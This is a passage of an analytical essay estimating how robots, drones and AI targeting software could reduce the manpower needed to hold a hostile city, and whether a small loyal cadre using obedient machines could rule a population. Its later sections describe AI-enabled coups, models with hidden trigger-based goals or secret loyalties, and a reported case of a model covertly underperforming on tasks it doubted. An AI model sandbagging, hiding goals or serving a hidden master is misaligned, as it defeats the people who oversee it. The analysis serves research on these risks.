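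The number of people a holder needs therefore depends partly on which side gets established first. If the holder registers the population, closes the borders and finds weapons before armed groups organise, it could keep much of the reduction in manpower that machines allow for watching and searching. If the groups already have drones, trained pilots and a friendly border, the holder will probably have to use many of the people freed from that work to defend its outposts and repair crews.

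## The people behind the machines, and an estimate of the total

Besides repair crews, a machine needs people to steer or supervise it, charge its batteries, watch what its cameras send back and fetch it when it breaks down. If a robot frees five sentries but takes five people to run, the holder's soldiers are safer but the force is no smaller. The number of people needed ranges from one for every hundred the machine replaces to more than it replaces.

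### Eight people for one drone

Jack Watling, a land-warfare specialist at RUSI, argues in *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces* (2024) that machines move soldiers to other jobs without reducing their number. He describes going out in June 2022 with a Ukrainian unit that wanted to fly a camera drone over Russian positions. The drone was autonomous, but launching it took a convoy of vehicles and eight people, who drove into no-man's-land, set up a communications array and held their position for several hours. The team included an operator, a technician, a communications specialist and soldiers to protect them. Planning the flight also required electronic-warfare operators to survey radio signals, and using the pictures required image analysts.

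Watling then considers an infantry squad of 12 soldiers in three teams, equipped with a surveillance drone and a small tracked robot that carries a machine gun. Two of the teams assault trenches, climb into buildings and deal with prisoners. The robot can't do any of this, so both teams stay as they are. The third team fires at the enemy while the others move, and the robot does that better than a human gunner. But Watling has seen robots keep shooting at targets they had already killed and get stuck at a farm gate, so a soldier has to supervise. A second soldier has to stay close in case the first is wounded. The drone operator, who sees only a screen, should not be alone near the enemy either. The equipment therefore makes the squad much deadlier but may not reduce its size.

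Grouping the robots in one unit reduces the number of gunners needed, since two people could oversee a platoon of robots armed with anti-tank missiles. But Watling expects the battalion to need the people this frees as fitters, software specialists and crews for the vehicles that tow back broken robots.

American drones provide the best-known numbers. The Predator and Reaper at first appeared to reduce the manpower needed, because a few two-person crews working in turn could watch one area all day. But the aircraft collected far more images and signals than their crews could examine, so the military added analysts. By the 2010s, Watling writes, as many as 150 people worked on a single Reaper orbit, a patrol that keeps one aircraft in the air continuously. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* puts the figure at about 170, and at 260 for the larger Global Hawk, including 160 image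 analysts. The roles listed in The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) add up to 212 people, who use four aircraft to watch one area for 24 hours. Of these, 28 are pilots or sensor operators and 77 do maintenance.

At 170 people each, ten continuous patrols over a hostile city would take 1,700 people. Many of them could work in another country. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that controlling drones from the United States cut the number of people deployed abroad to a third. Remote control also reduces the total number of soldiers needed if the army rotates its deployments. Two deployed soldiers can fill a seat around the clock by alternating twelve-hour shifts, but an army that deploys only a fifth of its soldiers at a time needs ten to keep that seat filled, compared with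 about five for a seat at home.

Armies and navies may also give new work to the people automation frees. According to an Atlantic Council commentary, a destroyer's five-inch gun took 15 to 27 sailors in the Second World War and takes six today, yet the whole crew was 329 then and is still between 300 and 400. The navy used the sailors it saved for missile defence, hunting submarines and launching cruise missiles. Comparing crew sizes understates the labour automation saved, because the modern ship does far more. An occupier could likewise keep the same control with fewer people or impose much closer control with the same number. The authorities in Xinjiang chose closer control, adding both cameras and police.

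### What Ukraine's supply robots save

The best evidence that robots save labour comes from their supply runs and evacuations in Ukraine. By 20 August 2026 they had carried out more than 100,000 front-line missions that year, according to Bidochko. The monthly count rose from 7,511 in January to more than four times that number in October (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). In the 3rd Assault Brigade, robots delivered 30 tonnes in January 2025 and were delivering 300 tonnes a month a year later.

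In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*, a robot manufacturer's director says that moving 500 kilograms can take ten soldiers carrying up to 50 kilograms each. At that rate, the 300 tonnes the robots move each month would take 6,000 loads, or 200 a night. If a soldier can make one trip a night, the robots do the work of roughly 200 soldiers. Media Center Ukraine's *3rd Assault Brigade revolutionizes logistics* (2025) gives the brigade's own average of 20 kilograms per person, which raises the estimate to 500. Robots also save manpower in evacuation, since a single stretcher case can take a medic and two bearers.

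The robots' crews use up part of that saving. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes a crew on the Kupiansk front whose robot moves at walking pace. Charging it between trips can take six to eight hours, and when it gets stuck in mud, soldiers walk several kilometres under the threat of drones to free it. The crew needs several robots so that some can work while others are being charged or repaired. The Modern War Institute at West Point reports that Ukrainian brigades also have workshops of 10 to 12 people in their drone battalions, and suggests that the United States assign some of the manpower it saves with robots to similar repair teams.

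Whether a robot reduces the number of people needed depends on how much it carries. Assume that four people run one robot: two operators, a technician and a driver who takes it to its starting point. If it delivers 500 kilograms twice a night, it replaces 20 porters, or five for each member of its crew. If mud and flat batteries limit it to 200 kilograms every other night, it replaces only two porters, fewer than its crew of four. A commander might still prefer the robot, because its crew are much less likely to die than porters are.

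Ukraine needs porters because drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. On a safe road, one driver in a five-tonne lorry can move the same load as 100 soldiers carrying 50 kilograms each. An occupier whose lorries can reach every police station would therefore gain little from supply robots, except at outposts under drone attack, like those in Mali and Myanmar. Bidochko also thinks other armies could copy another part of Ukraine's experience more easily than the labour saving.

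Reducing casualties also saves manpower. Ukraine's General Staff says that robotic systems have reduced casualties by up to 30%, according to the Modern War Institute. If a force of 20,000 lost 5% of its people to death and injury each year, and robots cut those losses by 30%, it would need 300 fewer replacements a year to stay the same size.

The manpower saving also disappears when the robots are lost. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports a Ukrainian claim that these losses force Russia to put troops and armoured vehicles back into supply runs. The figure of over 4,000 for 2026 is doubtful, since the General Staff's separate tally is only 3,213 since 2022. But an army that loses its robots has to find people for the work at short notice, so it cannot safely dismiss everyone the robots replaced.

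### How many machines one person can run

Most cheap drones in Ukraine have one operator each, and elsewhere several people usually run a single drone, according to RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*. The commentary argues for letting one person supervise many drones. The operator would tell a group to search an area or follow a vehicle and would approve any strike, while software flew the drones and kept them out of each other's way.

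Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer has already cut the people needed for a drone mission from nine to three, its founder told Defense One (2025). In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025), he says that one operator could control 20 or more drones, but that the number is lower in practice because each drone needs a team to carry, prepare and check it. Swarmer sells the software, so it has no reason to exaggerate that limit. American researchers also needed a team to run a mixed swarm of ground and air robots in five large field experiments. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a commander, an operator, an engineer who monitored the robots' condition, a field operations officer and field support staff.

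If each drone needs one operator and two handlers, 20 drones need 60 people. Letting one operator control all 20 reduces that to 41, a cut of about a third. To save much more, the drones would have to launch, land and recharge by themselves, so that a few technicians could look after all of them. Better navigation also reduces handling, because fewer drones get lost. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that with AI navigation, one or two drones per target can often do what otherwise takes eight or nine.

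Ground robots have started to drive themselves too. In November 2026 a Ukrainian National Guard regiment reported that one had covered nearly 20 kilometres in combat without human intervention, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First*. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to build a 3D model of it. Days later, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reported a similar operation, which the robot's maker also called a world first.

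The regiment says its operators can now concentrate on mines and enemy drones, so the robot makes their work easier but has not yet eliminated any operator positions. In a city where few drones threaten the robot, an operator could watch four more robots instead. A patrol robot's daily route also needs scanning only once, unless the street changes. Self-driving may therefore save more manpower in an occupation than at the front.

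### Twenty analysts in place of two thousand

The largest reported saving is in intelligence. The US military uses a software platform called Maven Smart System to find and choose targets. It combines drone video, satellite images and other data on one map, and AI marks possible targets for people to check. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an assessment of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. The assessment found that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000.

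A 99% reduction in staff is plausible given how they had spent their time. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that before such software people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, 60 people could do the analysis that had taken 2,000. AI that also counts vehicles and picks out targets could plausibly reduce this to 20.

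The comparison still somewhat overstates how much labor the software saves. It compares an exercise with a war, and it counts the targeting cell but not the engineers who maintain the platform or the crews of the aircraft that supply its data. The platform also had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers that it has roughly 80,000 now, so the military is using at least some of the labor saved to do more targeting. An occupier would benefit less than an air force does, because a missile launcher can be recognized by its appearance, whereas police who find a suspect in the data still have to learn whether he did anything.

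Software like Maven nevertheless removes much of the work that made the Reaper so labour-intensive. About a third of the staff behind the US Air Force's drones processed sensor data, according to a 2012 Defense Science Board report quoted by Time. If AI did nine-tenths of that work, the number of people needed for a patrol would fall from 170 to about 119. Most of those left would maintain the aircraft, fly them or command the people who do.

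### Which of Watling's premises have changed

Since Watling wrote in February 2024 that a tracked robot could not assault a trench, Ukrainian robots have captured positions and soldiers have surrendered to them. In *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology* (Liuksikov, 2025), the commander of a robot company says that after one attack in summer 2025, infantry occupied the position within 15 minutes without firing a shot. The robot that held a crossroads for 45 days showed that operators no longer have to stay beside their machines. Robots that recognise obstacles should get stuck at fewer farm gates, and AI does much of the monitoring that once took rooms full of analysts.

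Maintenance still takes people, and larger fleets need more of it. The number of Ukrainian units using ground robots rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026, according to UNITED24 Media. Almost every brigade now has a robot company or battalion, Farrell reports, so the army has created many jobs that did not exist three years ago. People also still enter buildings. A robot can broadcast a call to surrender over a loudspeaker, but troops then move in to detain the enemy soldiers and take them away.

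The company commander who spoke to Liuksikov thinks robots could take over up to 80% of an infantryman's tasks, but says they do not replace people, because people have to operate, maintain and improve them. Both can be true, since a soldier who no longer carries ammunition or lays mines may still be the only one who can clear a cellar. Retraining infantry as robot crews also takes time. The company's course lasts six weeks, and not every brigade can spare soldiers for training, according to Open Forum's *Metal goes first*.

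Watling wrote that the case for leaner land forces was "entirely without evidence". There is now some evidence that armies could use fewer porters, lookouts and image analysts, but still little that they could use fewer soldiers to search houses and make arrests.

### A formula for the total

To estimate how far a whole holding force could shrink, start with what people still do and add the jobs that the machines create:

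New total = work left to people in each function + support staff + work created by machine leads + reserve

In symbols, let *F* be the number of people a function takes without machines and *a* the share of its work that machines absorb. Machines then displace *F* × *a* people from that function. Let *D* be the number displaced from all functions together and *s* the number of support staff for each person displaced. With *L* for the people who follow up machine leads and *R* for the reserve, the total is

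*T* = Σ *F*(1 − *a*) + *sD* + *L* + *R*

If machines need *s* support staff for each person they replace, replacing one person saves only 1 − *s* people. For example, if the machines that replace two sentries need one technician, *s* is 0.5 and the net saving is one person. If *s* is above 1, buying machines makes the force larger.

The estimate below applies this to a hostile city, and every input is an assumption:

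- *Size (assumed):* the city has 1,000,000 inhabitants and the force has 20 people per 1,000, or 20,000 in all.
- *Split (assumed):* presence takes 8,000 people, intelligence gathering 2,000, movement control 4,000, guarding 4,000 and the reserve 2,000.
- *Absorption (assumed):* machines take over a chosen share of each function, which differs between the cases.
- *Support (assumed):* the machines need one support worker for every two people displaced in Case A and for every ten in Case B.
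- *Leads (assumed):* following up machine leads takes nobody extra at first, and then 1,000 officers in a variant of Case A.

There is little evidence to check the split against. Its figure for movement control, 4 per 1,000 inhabitants, is close to the 3.8 per 1,000 that Hebron's checkpoints would need with three soldiers on duty at each, but Hebron has unusually many checkpoints. Administrators would add about 80,000 people, most of them local, if they were as common as in rich countries.

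### Three cases

| People needed | Without machines | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 8,000 | 7,200 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| Intelligence gathering | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 0 |
| Movement control | 4,000 | 2,400 | 800 | 0 |
| Guarding | 4,000 | 2,400 | 800 | 0 |
| Support staff | 0 | 2,500 | 1,440 | 0 |
| Following up leads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reserve | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
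| *Total* | 20,000 | 17,500 | 7,040 | 8,000 |
| *Fall* | – | 12.5% | 65% | 60% |

Case A assumes that machines take over 10% of presence, 50% of intelligence gathering, and 40% each of movement control and guarding, which is roughly what current machines might manage. They can do some of the watching on patrol but few searches or arrests, and software can do most of the listening and translating but much less of the work with informants. The 40% is close to the savings in the earlier examples of a four-lane checkpoint and a site with eight watch posts. Those examples had already subtracted the people who supervise the machines, so Case A somewhat understates the savings.

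In Case A, machines displace 5,000 people but need 2,500 support staff, so the force falls from 20,000 to 17,500. The list of suspects the machines produce may then need checking. If that takes 1,000 extra officers, slightly fewer than in the earlier example where a new list of true and false leads arrives every month, the total is 18,500. The force would then be only 7.5% smaller than at the start, because checking leads would cancel two-fifths of the reduction.

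In Case B, machines do 80% of the work in all four functions and replace 14,400 people, with one support worker added for every ten people replaced. The force falls to 7,040, or about 7 per 1,000 inhabitants, slightly more than India had in Punjab. Machines would have to do most of what a patrol does, including searching homes and holding people who resist. They would also have to be reliable enough for one technician or operator to support the machines that replace ten soldiers. Ukraine's supply robots might reach that ratio on a good night, but no army has shown a ratio close to it for street patrols.

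Case C assumes that presence stays entirely human and that the work in every other function disappears, along with the reserve and all support staff. No real force could achieve this. Case C still requires 8,000 people, more than Case B, because machines do none of the work on the street.

Reducing the force to a cadre of 500 people would mean cutting manpower by 97.5%. Even if machines did all the work in the four functions, the support ratio in Case B would require 1,800 people, before any reserve. To reach 500 with no reserve, one support worker would have to be enough for every 36 people replaced by machines.

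### How large a reserve has to be

All these totals depend on the reserve, which stays at 2,000 in Cases A and B. Filling one seat around the clock takes five people, so 400 of the reserve are on duty at any moment, or 40 teams of ten. If the city has 120 incidents a day and each occupies a team for two hours, ten teams are busy on average and 30 are free for more serious incidents.

A rural province needs a larger reserve than a city, even if it has no more inhabitants or incidents, because its teams have farther to travel. In a city of 240 square kilometres, each team covers six square kilometres and can reach most of it within minutes. If the same million people live across 24,000 square kilometres of countryside, each team has to cover 600, an area roughly 25 kilometres across. A drone could get there first and watch, but a village under attack might wait half an hour for help.

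The reserve also has to cover for broken machines. The 14,400 people displaced in Case B would have filled about 2,880 seats at any moment. If a shared control link failed and every machine stopped, the 400 people on duty could fill 14% of those seats. Calling in all 2,000 would fill 69%, but only until they needed sleep. A cautious holder might want enough people to fill a quarter of the seats for as long as repairs took. That requires 720 people on duty at a time, and therefore a reserve of 3,600, which brings the total in Case B to 8,640. The manpower needed then falls by 57% instead of 65%.

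Separate control links would probably cost less than more reservists. If the machines run on eight independent networks and only one fails, the holder has to fill 360 seats, which the original reserve could do if little else was happening. An attacker who found a software fault shared by all eight networks could still disable all the machines at once.

### The inputs that matter most

The result in Case A depends most on how much of presence machines absorb and how many support staff they need. Raising the absorbed share of presence from 10% to 50% increases the fall in manpower from 12.5% to 20.5%. Needing one support worker for every ten people displaced, instead of every two, would alone increase it to 22.5%. Making both changes gives 37%. Perfect automation of intelligence gathering would give only 15%, because few people work in it. Better intelligence could still reduce the need for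 patrols and checkpoints if it let the police arrest bombers before they attacked, which would appear in the formula as a smaller *F* for those functions.

The support ratio has to include the people who protect the support staff. Global Security Review's *Beyond the Body Count* (2026) points out that robot crews, analysts and supply workers remain exposed if they are concentrated at vulnerable bases. Two technicians who need an escort of eight whenever they repair a camera count as ten people while they are out. In a very hostile district, the ratio could approach or exceed one, at least until the holding force reduced the attacks.

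How hostile the population is may affect the manpower needed more than any machine. If the population were as compliant as the Germans under the US Constabulary, 2.2 people per 1,000 inhabitants might be enough. The force would then number 2,200 without any robots, well below the total in Case B. A 77% reduction would bring it to about 500.

Better data could replace most of these assumptions. Duty rosters from a real occupation would show how many hours its soldiers spend on each function. To test presence, a police force or army could replace half the foot patrols in randomly chosen districts with drones and robots, then compare attacks and residents' willingness to report crimes with those in the other districts. The Philadelphia trial of foot patrols used a similar design. Such a trial would be easiest to run in a peaceful city, but the results would be a poor guide to a hostile town.

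Ukraine already has much of the data needed to estimate the support ratio for supply robots. Farrell reports that its units log every successful robot mission in a military software system and earn points to spend on equipment. The defence ministry could compare those logs with the hours that operators, drivers, workshops and contractors worked, and with the time soldiers took to carry the same loads. Police could measure the work created by leads that machines generate by recording how many hours officers spend on each lead and whether it proved right. The most useful record for estimating the reserve would be how many machines stopped working at the same time and how long each outage lasted.

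## Whether a small loyal group could hold a hostile population

Even if machines did 80% of the work of holding a city of one million people, the force in the earlier estimate would still number about 7,000. A cadre is a small group, loyal to a ruler or occupier, that directs the rest of the force or the machines. It might number 500 or fewer. Two works from 2025 give reasons to think that AI could eventually let a group that small rule a country.

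Davidson and colleagues worry that a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could deliberately take over a country using AI systems that obey only them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that needs no plot. They think states serve their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They expect competition to make governments and companies replace people with AI wherever it works better, leaving states with less reason to care what their citizens want.

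Both works mostly discuss how people could lose power over their own government. Applied to a hostile population, the argument needs five premises:

- Rulers now depend on many people who can refuse to obey.
- Machines can do those people's work.
- The machines will obey the small group.
- The group can keep the machines powered, repaired and supplied.
- The population cannot impose costs that the group is unwilling to bear.

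The conclusion fails if any one of these five premises is false. If each were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five are true would be 33%. The chance would be somewhat higher because the premises are linked, since robots able to replace soldiers could probably also replace many of the technicians who repair the robots.

The only part of the argument that is plainly true today is that rulers depend on people. Machines already do some of the work, but the claim that they could do nearly all of it is about AI more capable than humans and much better robots. Obedience, supplies and retaliation already matter for the machines in use, and they would matter far more to a small group with no soldiers to fall back on.

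### When soldiers refuse

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to take over the National Assembly. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, recounts how staff and members of parliament barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle, he pointed it at her, but he backed down after she asked whether he was ashamed of himself. The assembly voted that night to end martial law. Tokson argues that shame will not stop an automated system that is ordered to use deadly force.

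East Germany's rulers had a similar experience. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched against them in Leipzig. Thousands of police and soldiers stood ready to break up the march, but local leaders and commanders let it pass. The regime collapsed within months, despite its large secret police.

Refusal often fails, however. In Beijing that same year, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The leadership removed him and found other commanders, whose soldiers killed at least hundreds of people. Many dictators have used human soldiers and police to rule for decades over people who hated them.

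Davidson offers an explanation in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book about military coups. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid a bloodbath, so each does what he expects the others to do. Even a ruler whom most soldiers dislike can keep their obedience as long as each expects the rest to obey, but can lose the whole army overnight if that expectation changes.

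A sensible ruler therefore avoids orders that might start a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues make the related point that a government cannot do too much harm to its security forces or to the part of the population they come from. This restrains rulers even in years when nobody refuses an order. It gives little protection to the rest of the population, such as most Syrians under the Assads, who drew their officers largely from the Alawite minority.

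Machines can weaken the restraint long before they replace every soldier. Tokson points out that a commander whose police force is largely automated has fewer officers to win over. The force also has fewer people who might report what it does.

### Seizing power with a tenth of the army

Nobody has yet shown a robot that can do all of a holding force's work, but such robots might be cheap. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 an hour once factories make them in large numbers. A force of 20,000 people can fill about 4,000 posts around the clock. Robots could fill those posts for about $630 million a year at $18 an hour. At $1 an hour, they would cost about $35 million a year, or less than $2,000 for each person they replaced.

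Davidson replies that a small group may not need to replace everyone. In the interview he suggests that a tenth of a country's military machines could be enough for a coup if the other nine-tenths did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Coups by human soldiers have succeeded with only a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene. In June 2023 the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent a column most of the way to Moscow while nearly all of the army stood aside, before he called off the advance.

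This reply works well for seizing power but less well for holding it. A coup may last only a day, and it needs most people only to stay at home. Afterwards, somebody has to patrol the streets and run the waterworks for years. Davidson himself mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society would not cooperate. He expects that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refuse, which again assumes machines that can do nearly everything.

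### Who holds the keys

Most armed machines in use today obey whoever holds the controls. According to Davidson and colleagues, armies design their AI systems to follow instructions and leave human operators responsible for staying within the law. A small loyal group could therefore get a drone to obey fairly easily, as long as the group trusted the operator.

The manufacturer may also keep some control over its robots. In 2022 Russian troops looted farm machinery worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. Some of it reached Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away by road, where a remote lock kept it from starting. A company that can send software updates to a robot can usually also disable it or change what it does, so a cadre that bought all its robots from one foreign company could lose them all within hours.

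To avoid this, the cadre could demand the cryptographic keys that authorise updates. It could also run a publicly downloadable AI model on its own computers. No supplier could then cut it off, but the cadre would need its own engineers to maintain and check the software, and an engineer could use that access to betray it.

The US government has fought a supplier in court over limits on military use of its AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In February and March 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's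 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

At an appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer answered that a government that distrusts a model can decline to buy it. Thayer (2026) sides with the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical AI system.

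The courts have disagreed. In August the California judge, Rita Lin, called the record behind the government's actions "slim" and ruled the designation unlawful. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

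The Pentagon can hire thousands of engineers and choose among several suppliers. If it still worries that a company could change a model the military depends on, a cadre of 500 would have much more reason to worry.

### Machines that refuse, and machines that pretend

An AI developer can also train a model to refuse some orders. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Davidson and colleagues had recommended rules of this kind so that AI systems that replace soldiers and officials would keep some of those people's ability to refuse orders.

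Such rules apply only to models whose developers adopt them. A cadre could choose a different model, or take one with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and train the refusals out of it. The rules would still make a takeover harder if the best models followed them and the cadre had to use worse ones.

Users can at least see when a model openly refuses a task, but in November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some tasks it had ethical doubts about. A ruler whose targeting software did the same might find out only when the machines failed to stop an uprising.

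The machines might also have the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe, in which an AI system appears to serve its owner but follows another person's hidden instructions. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until a trigger appears. Davidson and colleagues considered this deception basic and easy to discover when they wrote, but they expect more advanced AI to hide such goals much better and pass them on to the systems it helps build. The chief executive of an AI company might then control an army that a president believed was under his command.

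Some defences against the subversion of military AI would make the ruler depend again on people who can refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying military AI from several independent suppliers, so that no single one can subvert most of the force, and installing an off-switch that humans control and that works regardless of the AI's judgement. A cadre might want both for its own protection. But each extra supplier is another company that could withdraw its support, and whoever holds the switch can disarm the ruler.

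Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Such states control people through fear of punishment and appeals to loyalty, but neither works on an AI agent, which nobody can jail and which can only simulate devotion to a party or nation. An agent can also copy itself or move across borders. Veitch adds that automation will leave these states with more unemployed and angry citizens.

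Kulveit and colleagues think AI would attract the same rulers, because AI officials would not take bribes, build their own power bases or act on personal convictions, provided someone can control them. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can. If engineers can test a program, retrain it and switch it off, a ruler does not need it to feel loyal, and in that respect it is easier to control than a general. Veitch's warning applies best to highly autonomous agents whose owners cannot predict their behaviour, and much less to a camera network that recognises faces.

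An unreliable AI would not necessarily protect the population. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes a president who wrongly believes that his robot army is loyal. His coup could still succeed, and the AI could replace him later.

### Power, parts and repairs

Afghanistan's air force shows how quickly complex machines can become useless without people to maintain them. In January 2021 the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction reported a military assessment that none of the force's aircraft types could stay fit for combat for more than a few months without contractors. The contractors left that summer, and the government fell in August. The government had many other problems, including soldiers who had stopped fighting, but grounded aircraft made it harder to supply and defend isolated garrisons.

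A cadre could stockpile machines instead of repairing them. If it started with 5,000 robots and lost 1% of them each month, it would still have about 4,430 after a year. At 10% a month, it would have about 1,410. Residents could therefore weaken the cadre considerably by destroying robots, even if they never hurt any of its members. The cadre would also need electricity, ammunition and replacement batteries, and would have to guard the places that supply them.

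A foreign occupier can make and repair machines at home, where the workers may support the war or at least want the wages. A regime can buy machines from foreign suppliers who may not care how it uses them, but a foreign government can stop the shipments. Davidson and colleagues describe a future in which robots build and repair other robots, so that neither occupier nor regime would need many human technicians. Until then, the loyal group would depend on a much larger group of people who have some power to refuse, though many of them would live where the hostile population could not reach them.

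### Hurting people when machines do the fighting

Residents who destroy a robot cost its owner money. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, argues that this loss will often be too small to make a technologically advanced state give up, so its opponents will look for people to attack. With no enemy soldiers in reach, they may turn to the state's leaders, supply workers, allies and civilians at home. Gartzke cites Somalia in 1993, where the deaths of 18 Americans in Mogadishu persuaded President Clinton to withdraw.

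A state that fights with machines also reveals little about how much it is willing to suffer. Sending 10,000 soldiers shows that a government will risk their lives, but it may send robots when it cares only enough to risk equipment. In Gartzke's account, insurgents therefore have reason to hold out and test whether a modest number of deaths would make the government leave.

The tactic can fail badly. Attacks on civilians on 11 September 2001 led the United States to invade Afghanistan, and the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 led Israel to invade Gaza. Insurgents may also be unable to reach a distant country. An occupier could therefore sustain a robot occupation for a long time, especially if it valued the territory more than the United States valued Somalia.

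People who lose on the battlefield can still refuse to cooperate. Saddam Hussein kept his troops in Kuwait through weeks of bombing in 1991, and coalition ground forces had to drive them out. Gartzke concludes that winning from the air requires the loser's active assistance. Residents of a hostile town could likewise lose every fight with an occupier's robots and still hide fighters or do their jobs badly, and the occupier would have to decide whether the town was worth holding.

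### Foreign occupier or domestic regime

A foreign occupier can keep its cadre and machine operators at home, beyond the reach of most insurgents. Its soldiers have no relatives in the crowd, so they are probably less likely to refuse an order to fire on it. Its main weakness is that it knows little about the population, though AI that translates and reads records would help.

Residents also know that the occupier can leave, so anyone who cooperates has to consider what the neighbours will do afterwards. If the occupier sends only machines, leaving looks even easier, and cooperation becomes riskier.

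A domestic regime already has the tax files, the identity cards and decades of police reports. Its rulers may face prison or death if they lose power, so residents have less reason to expect them to give up. But its cadre lives in the country, and many of its enforcers have relatives among the people they police. Regimes have long tried to avoid this problem by using outsiders. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy, which rules a mostly Shia population, has recruited police from Pakistan, Jordan and other countries. During mass protests in 2011, it also brought in troops and police from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

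Robots would serve the same purpose as those foreign police but would not need wages. Obedient machines would therefore change more for a regime than for an occupier, whose soldiers are already strangers to the population. Ending protests also takes less local knowledge than finding a hidden cell, and a regime has more of that knowledge than an occupier. So a small loyal group could more plausibly hold a population at home than abroad, provided it can protect itself in its own capital.

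Rules against coups could leave occupied people unprotected. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens while allowing their use in foreign countries. This would make it harder for a president to use the weapons against protesters, but it would not stop an occupier from using them against a foreign population.

### Whether a smaller cadre is safer

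A ruler can watch 20 people far more closely than 20,000, and can pay each of them far more. Paying 20,000 soldiers and police $30,000 each costs $600 million a year. For the same money, each member of a cadre of 500 could receive $1.2 million, a strong reason to stay loyal. A smaller group also has fewer members who might turn against the ruler. If each person has a 1% chance of turning in a given year, about 200 people in a force of 20,000 will do so. In a cadre of 20, the chance that anyone will is 18%.

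But each member of a small cadre can do far more damage than an ordinary soldier. A soldier who deserts takes a rifle and his knowledge of one unit's plans. If 20 people share control of the machines equally, one of them can hand over a twentieth of the force, or switch it off. Someone who controlled a tenth of the machines might even overthrow the ruler, for the reason Davidson gives, if the other machines were set to do nothing in a crisis. A bomb at one meeting could also kill everyone who knows how to run the system.

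Splitting the keys reduces these risks. Suppose an order takes effect only if three of five key-holders approve it, and each has a 5% chance of turning against the ruler in a given year. If they turn independently, three or more will turn in the same year only about once every 860 years. Plotters talk to each other, so the real risk would be much higher, but no single traitor could seize or stop the machines. However, a ruler who holds one key would need two other people to agree to every order.

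This is close to what Davidson and colleagues recommend as a safeguard against coups. They want orders to large groups of autonomous weapons to require approval from several people, or to pass through officers who each control a few. A ruler who accepts such a system depends on others again, though on far fewer than an ordinary dictator does. Keeping sole control would make the ruler safer from the cadre, but the ruler could then lose power through a stroke or one stolen password.

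Davidson and colleagues point out that a ruler could eventually replace even the closest allies with AI. A security chief who expects to become unnecessary in three years has a reason to act against the ruler before then. Steadily improving machines could therefore make the loyal group less stable for a while, even as they make the population easier to control.

### Rule by threat

A small group might also rule without administering anyone. Suppose 50 people with several thousand armed drones announce that they will kill anyone who disobeys, and leave the population to organise its own food, water and schools. They would need no market patrols or clerks, so most manpower estimates for holding a city would not apply to them.

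Gartzke distinguishes conquest from coercion. Knocking a man out and searching his pockets is an example of conquest, while saying "give me your money" is coercion, because the victim still has to decide whether to comply. A small group with drones would have few people to seize things directly, so it would rely almost entirely on coercion.

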